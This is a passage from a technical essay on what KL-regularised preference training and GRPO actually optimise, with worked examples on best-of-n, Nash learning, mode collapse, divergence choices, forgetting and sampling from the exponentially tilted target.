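| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Tuning gained one to three percentage points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi. Phi's score received the largest weight in every case, so much of the improvement came from letting a stronger model choose among a weaker model's answers. A single sample from Phi was still more accurate than the answers chosen from any pool written by another model.

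### Best-of-n

Best-of-n involves no training, but keeping the best of n draws from the reference model still defines a distribution. Suppose no two responses have the same reward, and let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model is no better than y. The best of n draws is no better than y only if all n are, which has probability F(y)<sup>n</sup>. Therefore

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - \big(F(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^n$$

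Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward in the three-response example were 100 instead of 2, best-of-n would give exactly the same distribution, while the tilt at β = 1 would put almost all the probability on C. A developer who uses best-of-n therefore doesn't have to worry about the scale of the reward, but a tiny lead counts as much as a large one.

When each response is very unlikely, as in free text, the formula is approximately

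$$\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \approx n\,F(y)^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log F(y)}$$

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but with log F as the score and λ = n − 1. It matches the tilt by the original reward only if the reward is a linear function of log F.

This form also gives the KL divergence. Give each response an interval of length π_ref(y) between 0 and 1, with better responses further to the right. Drawing a response is then like drawing a uniform number, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. The largest number v has density nv<sup>n−1</sup>, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

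$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\log\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Replacing the number with the response it belongs to discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound, and it is nearly exact when every response has low probability. For n = 4 the bound is 0.636 nats, while the actual divergence in the three-response example is 0.560 nats.

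Best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.063, 0.347 and 0.590, with a mean reward of 1.528. The tilt with the same mean reward gives them probabilities of 0.110, 0.252 and 0.638, at a KL divergence of 0.529 nats. Best-of-4's KL divergence is therefore 0.030 nats higher than necessary for that mean reward. We can make the same comparison for normally distributed rewards, where the largest possible gain in mean reward at a given KL divergence is √(2KL) standard deviations.

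| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n reaches more than 90% of the possible gain in every row, but the agreement depends on the distribution of rewards. When rare responses have extreme rewards, the tilt concentrates on them, while best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before. In the earlier example, the flawed response with probability 0.001 appears 1.6% of the time under best-of-16 and 29% of the time under the tilt at β = 0.5. The n-fold limit also means that the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is at most n.

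Soft best-of-n also draws n responses but picks one with probability proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>, so the choice depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. As n grows, the sampled distribution approaches the tilt. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* cites a proof that the KL divergence from the tilt to the sampled distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

### Nash learning from human feedback

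IPO rewards a response for beating responses drawn from a fixed distribution. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, the opponent is the policy itself. Each of two players chooses a policy to maximize the fraction of comparisons it wins, minus a penalty of β for every nat of KL divergence from the reference model.

Against a fixed opponent, a player faces the standard objective, with the probability of winning as the reward. The best reply is therefore an exponential tilt. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so the solution satisfies

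$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

where P(y ≻ π*) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π*. The policy appears on both sides, so the formula describes the solution without giving it directly. The rewards also change with β, so varying β no longer traces a single exponential family.

The choice of opponent can determine which response the target favors. Suppose the reference model gives a poor response 90% of the time and each of two good responses, A and B, 5% of the time. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to the poor response 70% of the time, and B to the poor response 90% of the time. At β = 0.05, the targets are as follows.

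| Target | A | B | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, opponents from the reference model | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Nash | 74% | 17% | 9% |

IPO favours B because it beats a response that the trained model hardly ever gives. The Nash policy is compared mostly with good responses, so it favours A, which beats each of the others. Gölz and colleagues relate this to voting theory. Without a KL limit, RLHF corresponds to the Borda rule, which picks the option with the largest share of wins, and Nash learning corresponds to a rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a mixture that no other mixture beats.

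Learning such a policy from fixed data is harder than learning a reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Their self-play version of χPO has a guarantee, but it requires the data to cover a wider set of policies.

### What GRPO optimises

Fan treats group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as an approximation to the standard objective and sets aside the implementation details. In 2025, Vojnovic and Yun derived a stationary policy for GRPO, meaning one that the average update leaves unchanged, and found that it isn't exponential. Two details of the algorithm explain the disagreement.

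For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and turns each reward into an advantage A by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the original version, it then adds a penalty for each sample. With ρ = π_ref/π, the penalty is

$$\beta\,(\rho - \log\rho - 1)$$

Since ρ averages to one over the policy's own samples, the average of the bracket is exactly KL(π‖π_ref). The gradient is another matter. The software differentiates the penalty at the sampled responses but ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. Because ∇log π averages to zero, the resulting gradient is

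$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla(\rho-\log\rho-1)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$$

So the penalty that developers see in their logs is the usual KL, but the model follows the gradient of the forward KL. If we treat a response as a single choice and assume large groups, the stationary policy is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

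This is the forward-KL formula with the advantage as the reward. The constant Λ equals β because advantages average to zero.

To separate the two details, take a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 1. The stationary success rates are

| | Gradient of the usual KL | Gradient of GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
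| Rewards minus the mean | 23% | 32% |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | 45% | 59% |

The top left entry is the standard target, and the bottom right is GRPO. With the usual gradient, dividing by the standard deviation still gives an exponential tilt and changes only its strength. The effective coefficient becomes β times the standard deviation of the rewards under the final policy. Changing the penalty's gradient changes the target's formula.

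With yes-or-no rewards, the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's takes only two values, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, so every such policy is also an exponential tilt at some strength. GRPO's 59% is the tilt with β ≈ 0.39. For verifiable rewards, GRPO's stationary policy is therefore a tilt of the reference model, but not at the β in the settings. With graded rewards, such as those from a learned reward model, the policy generally isn't a tilt by the reward at any β.

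Correcting the gradient but still dividing by the standard deviation can cause a new problem. As the success rate approaches 100%, the standard deviation approaches zero, and the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers grows without limit. In the example, when β is below about 0.70, the usual KL cannot balance this gap, and the policy moves towards a 100% success rate. The gradient of GRPO's own penalty always balances the gap at some lower success rate.

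GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a short correct answer gets more weight than each token in a long one. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Developers often set β to zero when training with verifiable rewards, which leaves the objective without a unique target.

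## How closely can training or sampling reach the target?

The formula for π* gives the odds between any two complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To sample from the target this way, it would need the target's probabilities for every next token. These involve a sum over all possible continuations, so the difficulty of computing Z recurs at every step.

### The target one token at a time

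Let V(s) again be the average of e<sup>r/β</sup> over the reference model's completions of a prefix s. Adding up the target's probabilities for all responses that begin with s gives

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{y\text{ begins with }s}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,V(s)}{Z}$$

Dividing this expression for s followed by a token t by the same expression for s alone cancels Z and gives the earlier next-token rule. We can restate the rule with V measured in units of reward, as the soft value v:

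$$v(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big], \qquad \pi^*(t\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{v(st)-v(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each next-token distribution is therefore an exponential tilt of the reference model's, with the soft value in place of the reward. The soft value is β log Z before the first token and equals the reward once the response is complete.

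Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is "guess" or "solve", and the second is an answer, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reference model picks "guess" 80% of the time. It is right 10% of the time after "guess" and 50% after "solve". At β = 0.5, a right answer has weight e² ≈ 7.39.

| First token | V | Soft value | Reference probability | Target probability | Target's success rate afterwards |
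|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 1.64 | 0.247 | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| solve | 4.19 | 0.717 | 20% | 39% | 88% |

The target succeeds 62% of the time overall. A model that tilted only the second token, where the reward arrives, would still guess 80% of the time and succeed 54% of the time.

*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model for reinforcement learning using a tilt that leaves out the soft value. It adds a constant to the score of the example answer's token at each position and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. Zhao, Ma and colleagues call this a surrogate for the full target, since it ignores how the rest of the response is likely to go. Even so, after the same reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% on six benchmarks with this preparation, compared with 55.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

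With a yes-or-no reward, V(s) = 1 − p(s) + p(s)e<sup>1/β</sup>, where p(s) is the probability that the reference model completes the prefix s correctly. A network that predicted p(s) exactly would be enough to produce the target. But p(s) can be very hard to compute, even if checking a finished answer is easy. If the prefix states a logic puzzle, for example, the exact probability of the next token depends on how many solutions begin with that token, and nobody knows a fast way to count these for every puzzle. Dymetman cites a result by Lin and colleagues that, for some ordinary language models and simple verifiers, no model of the same kind can match the filtered model (the reference model conditioned on a correct answer).

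### What a limited model does instead

When the network can't represent the target, training can at best find the policy closest to it in reverse KL among those the network can represent. Dymetman examines what this policy looks like in an example small enough to compute exactly. Each response is a sequence of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible responses. A response is valid if its first and last tokens are the same, which is true of nine of the 27. The base model produces a valid response about 35% of the time.

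The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It chooses the third token without access to the first, so it can't learn the rule directly. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent on the exact objective, starting close to the base model.

| λ = 1/β | Entropy | Probability of 000 | Rest of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 37% | spread over about 19 sequences |
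| 5 | 1.10 | 63% | 111 has 20%, 222 has 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 97% | 020 has 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 99.3% | |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% | |

As β shrinks, the success rate approaches 100% and nearly all the probability goes to one sequence, 000. The filtered model gives 000 only about a third of its probability and has an entropy of about 2.0.

Dymetman argues that the bigram class contains much better approximations to the filtered model than the collapsed policy. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. The collapsed policy's total variation distance from the filtered model is 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the best bigram policy he found. The forward KL, KL(filtered‖policy), is 6.3 nats for the collapsed policy and 1.02 nats for the best bigram policy.

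The best bigram policy under forward KL is hardly closer to the target than the base model, whose forward KL is −log 0.35 ≈ 1.05 nats. The policy produces valid sequences only 39% of the time, so it would be of little use to a developer who wanted them.

Misspecification, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, explains only part of it. In a bigram model, the first and last tokens are independent given the middle one. They can always agree only if the middle token determines both, so a bigram policy that is always valid can produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token. Misspecification therefore forces the policy to lose at least six of the nine valid sequences as β approaches 0.

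A bigram model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions and always be valid, so the policy doesn't have to collapse to one sequence. Together these sequences have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, compared with 33% for 000 alone, so this policy scores β log(0.51/0.33) ≈ 0.4β higher on the objective than always producing 000. The policy at λ = 5 is close to it. The further collapse at λ = 10 and above must therefore be a failure of optimisation. At λ = 100 the collapse lowers the score by only about 0.004, so the objective does little to steer gradient ascent away from it.

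Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. He repeated the experiment with a policy that could use both earlier tokens and so could represent the target exactly. For large λ, gradient descent from the base model still collapsed to a single sequence, because the strong early push towards valid sequences took it there before it got near the target. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β in stages, although he did not pursue the idea.

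Collapse is not inevitable either. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a policy over 100 actions with two separate rewarded regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive KL coefficient they tried. Self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen one of its correct answers, collapsed to one region at every setting.

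Self-distillation loses variety because it has a different target. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the optimum is an exponential tilt of the reference model whose score is the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x, \text{demonstration})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over the correct answers used as demonstrations. Two equally correct answers get different scores if one of them resembles the usual demonstrations more closely. Since common answers supply most of the demonstrations, the target itself tends to favour them.

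### Different ways of fitting the same target

The f-divergences discussed earlier compared the policy with the reference model, so changing the divergence changed the target. A developer can also keep the target fixed and change the divergence between the policy and that target. If the network can match the target exactly, every such divergence has the same minimum, but the choice of divergence may affect the path training takes towards it.

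Write p for the target and ρ = p(y)/π(y) for the factor by which the policy underproduces a response. The gradients of the two KL divergences are

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\rho\;\nabla\log\pi\big], \qquad \nabla\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\rho\;\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

We can estimate both from the policy's own samples. KL-penalised reinforcement learning uses the gradient on the left. The one on the right leads to the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Khalifa and colleagues used to fit their targets with required averages. In 2023 Go and colleagues extended DPG to all f-divergences. One subfamily, the α-divergences, runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. In each case, training multiplies ∇log π by a weight that depends on ρ:

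| Divergence | Weight | ρ = 100 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 1) | log ρ | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| α = 0.5 | 2(√ρ − 1) | 18 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | ρ − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |

Forward KL strongly reinforces a good response that the policy rarely gives, but only mildly discourages a bad one. Its large weights also make training noisy, since a few rare samples can dominate an update. Reverse KL treats giving good responses too rarely and bad ones too often symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, but it can't use the filtered model as its target.

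DPG needs an estimate of Z because ρ contains the normalised target. For a single prompt, an error in Z changes only the size of the average update. With many prompts, it also changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

### Fitting the filtered model

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the filtered model. Its method, α-DPG, uses the weights above for a chosen α, divided by a constant. When α is close to 1, all correct answers have nearly the same weight. At α = 0.999, for instance, the rescaled weight is about 0.005 for a correct answer with ρ = 100, 0 for one with ρ = 1, and −1 for any wrong answer. Training then works almost like plain reinforcement learning on correctness and does little to preserve variety.

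They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and could already write Lean proofs. They used about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. For each test problem, they drew 256 proofs and compared the probability of success in one attempt with the probability of at least one success in 256.

GRPO without a KL penalty was much better than the starting model when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting model was better with 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other method and improved on the starting model's single-attempt accuracy. With α of 0.995 or more, its single-attempt accuracy matched that of the reinforcement-learning methods, and it usually solved more problems in 256 attempts than they did. ReMax, one of these methods, solved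 more problems in 256 attempts than α-DPG did with α = 0.999, but its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower.

The trained models were still far from the filtered model, which succeeds every time on any problem that the starting model can solve at all. Even at α = 0.25, the trained model failed to solve three problems that the starting model had solved within the same number of attempts. GRPO with a strong KL penalty did equally well on this measure. On one problem that the researchers examined in detail, the model trained using GRPO without the penalty wrote the same proof 16 times.

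Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety. Their results show that the choice matters, but the comparison with penalty-free GRPO doesn't isolate its effect. Without a penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, so GRPO has no single target from which to measure a reverse KL. They also leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy the network can represent or because it changes the path of training. To test this, they suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path must matter.

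Their implementation also departs from the exact divergence by capping the weights, because training with small α was unstable. At α = 0.25, a correct answer's weight stops increasing once the policy underproduces it by more than a factor of about 25.

No weighting helps with answers the policy never samples. Suppose the policy has collapsed to one correct answer y. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the policy's own samples, so their estimate would be π_ref(y), the reference model's probability of y. The estimated target then assigns y probability 1, and the policy appears to match it perfectly. Forward KL can preserve an answer the policy still samples occasionally, but an answer that has disappeared can't be recovered by training on the policy's own samples.

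### Learning the partition function

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a small network to predict log Z for each prompt. In the notation used here, the basic loss for a sampled response is

$$\Big(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\pi(y\mid x) - \lambda r(x,y) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)^2$$

where Z_φ is the network's estimate. The loss is zero for every response exactly when the policy equals the tilt and Z_φ equals Z. They take this squared loss from generative flow networks, a method for sampling objects in proportion to a reward.

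Zhu and colleagues show that if the responses come from the current policy, FlowRL's average gradient for the policy is 2∇KL(π‖π*). KL-penalised reinforcement learning already follows this direction. The contrast they draw between matching a distribution of rewards, as FlowRL does, and maximising reward therefore applies to training without a KL penalty.

For long answers, they also divide both log-probabilities by the length of the response, and this changes the target. The loss is now zero when

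$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = |y|\,\big(\lambda \hat r(x,y) - \log Z_\phi(x)\big)$$

where r̂ is the standardised reward. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this has the effect of multiplying λ by 1,000, and they had already set λ to 15. Two correct answers also no longer keep their reference odds unless they have the same length, because the longer one gains more.

On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL averaged 48.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. FlowRL was also ahead on three programming benchmarks, and a language model scored its solutions nearly twice as high as PPO's for variety. Because FlowRL adjusts the tilt for length, these results don't show that the original tilt is a better target.

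A later comparison did not reproduce FlowRL's advantage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, trained a different 7-billion-parameter model and found that FlowRL averaged 40.2% on mathematics and GRPO averaged 42.5%. They were promoting a competing method and may have tuned FlowRL less carefully, but the result makes it doubtful that FlowRL's gains carry over to other models and training data.

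### Matching a distribution within a group

The competing method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), avoids the need for Z by comparing distributions only over a group of sampled responses. It applies one softmax to the responses' rewards and another to the policy's average log-probability per token for each response. The loss is the squared difference between the two resulting distributions. Li and colleagues use it as a stable substitute for forward KL and add it to the GRPO loss.

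The DMPO paper states that driving this loss to zero makes the policy sample responses in proportion to the exponential of their rewards. This would be true if the loss used the log-probability of the whole response, but it uses the average per token. At a temperature of 1, a reward difference of 1 therefore requires a difference of 1 nat per token. For responses of 400 tokens, about the length DMPO produced, the better response would have to be e<sup>400</sup> times as likely as the worse one. The group's target also omits the reference model, so DMPO doesn't aim at the exponential tilt of that model.

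Li and colleagues mainly tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution relative to one from a conventional solver and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO raised the average score from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on image problems. The matching loss alone scored 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's 38.4%, so the gain came from combining the matching loss with GRPO. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

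These scores measure the quality of solutions, which is only indirect evidence of their variety. The policy trained with DMPO had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning along different lines, but it could also mean that the policy's solutions varied less.

### Forgetting

A model may also lose abilities it had before training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this with a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. Suppose the ideal model shows the old behaviour with probability a and the trained model shows it with probability b. If the two behaviours never produce the same response and the model has learned each correctly, then how much it forgets depends only on b.

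Fine-tuning on examples of the new behaviour alone minimises forward KL from those examples, which is log(1/(1 − b)). The minimum is at b = 0, so the old behaviour disappears even though the model could represent it perfectly. Minimising reverse KL to the ideal mixture instead gives

$$b\log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

which has its minimum at b = a. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan summarise this as forward KL forgetting and reverse KL remembering.

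The two cases differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence. The paper's formulas show that forward KL to the ideal mixture also has its minimum at b = a. Reverse KL to the new behaviour alone would also lead to b = 0. Forgetting in this setup therefore depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour. The replay result agrees with this, since the model keeps the old behaviour in the same proportion as it appears in the fine-tuning examples. With reverse KL to the mixture, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but ensures that training batches contain some examples of the old behaviour.

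The direction of the divergence affects how training disturbs an old behaviour that the model keeps. When the old and new behaviours are Gaussians of the same shape, the reverse-KL gradient on the old one is exponentially small in the squared distance between them, so new learning hardly affects it.

An exponential tilt with finite β includes every behaviour of the reference model, and in this sense protects against forgetting. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan similarly conclude that OAPL, which trains towards a tilt of a frozen reference, can keep or reweight behaviours the reference already has but can't restore missing ones. Their analysis places the old and new behaviours under the same prompt, but in practice old abilities often concern prompts that don't appear in preference training. The KL penalty isn't measured on those prompts, so the target doesn't specify how the model should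 respond to them.

### Sampling from the target without training

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use more computation on each response. Rejection sampling from the filtered model draws from the reference model until an answer is correct, which takes 1/p draws on average if the reference model's success rate is p. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is −log p, so the average number of draws is e<sup>KL</sup>.

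For other rewards, we accept a response with probability e<sup>(r − r_max)/β</sup>, where r_max is the highest possible reward. The average number of draws is then the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y). In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, this is 0.529/0.2 ≈ 2.6, while e<sup>KL</sup> is only 1.4 because KL measures the average log-ratio, not the largest. Rejection sampling requires an upper bound on the reward. A loose bound still gives exact samples, but it multiplies the average number of draws by e<sup>1/β</sup> for each unit of reward that it is too high.

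Importance sampling draws n responses from the reference model and weights each by e<sup>r/β</sup>, which doesn't require r_max. Picking one of them with probability proportional to its weight is soft best-of-n. For estimating averages, n weighted responses are about as accurate as n/C samples from the target, where C is the target's coverage coefficient, the average of π*/π_ref under π*. C is at least e<sup>KL</sup>, and it equals e<sup>2KL</sup> if rewards are normally distributed.

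| KL from reference (nats) | e<sup>KL</sup> | C for normal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 403 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> |

The second column shows roughly how many draws it takes before responses typical of the target begin to appear. The third shows how many draws are needed to estimate an average as precisely as one direct sample would. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their models, neither method is practical.

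We can reduce the number of draws needed by sampling from a trained policy π and weighting each response by π_ref e<sup>r/β</sup>/π. The number then depends on KL(π*‖π), which forward-KL training reduces. A collapsed policy is a very poor choice of π. In the bigram experiment, sampling the filtered model takes about 2.9 draws from the base model. The collapsed policy's forward KL of 6.3 nats implies on the order of 500 draws, even though nearly all of its own sequences are valid.

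Markov chain methods start from one response and repeatedly propose a change. If each proposal y′ is a fresh draw from the reference model, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts it in place of the current response y with probability

$$\min\big\{1,\;e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\big\}$$

The reference probabilities cancel, so the rule needs neither Z nor r_max. After many steps, the distribution of the current response is close to the target. In the worst case, however, the method is no faster than rejection sampling, because the chain can take many steps to reach a response that is rare under the reference model but has much of the target's probability.

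A proposal can instead keep the beginning of the current response and have the reference model rewrite the rest. If the cutting point doesn't depend on the response, the acceptance rule stays the same. This helps when a good beginning is hard to find, because the chain can keep it from one step to the next. But the chain can move between two solutions with different first tokens only by rewriting the whole response, so it may stay near one of them for a very long time. No simple formula relates the compute required to KL, and a chain that is stuck may look as if it has converged.

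Sequential Monte Carlo generates many responses in parallel. The reference model extends each unfinished response, or prefix, by a token or a line, and the method then copies promising prefixes and drops unpromising ones. The twisted version identifies promising prefixes using an estimate of V(s), called a twist function. At each step, it weights each prefix by its new estimate divided by its previous one.

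In the two-token example, about 800 of 1,000 copies of the reference model would begin with a guess and about 200 with an attempt to solve the problem. Weighting the guesses by 1.64 and the attempts by 4.19, then resampling, leaves about 610 guesses and 390 attempts, which are the target's proportions. If the estimate of V is wrong, the true reward corrects the weights at the end, so the samples still approach the target as their number grows. With no information about V before the end, the method reduces to importance sampling.

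The advantage comes from dividing the KL divergence into smaller steps. The target's total divergence from the reference model is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 10 nats spread evenly over 100 tokens is 0.1 nat per token. If the twist function is accurate and the problem is favourable, the number of copies required then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response instead of exponentially in the total KL. Dividing the response into steps doesn't help if nearly all of the 10 nats fall on one token.

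A good twist function is hard to obtain because it must estimate the same average over completions that makes the exact next-token rule hard to compute. A developer can train a network to predict V from completed samples, but when β is small, rare successes dominate the average and may be missing from the training data. Repeated copying also leaves many responses with the same beginning, so 1,000 finished responses may contain only a few independent attempts.
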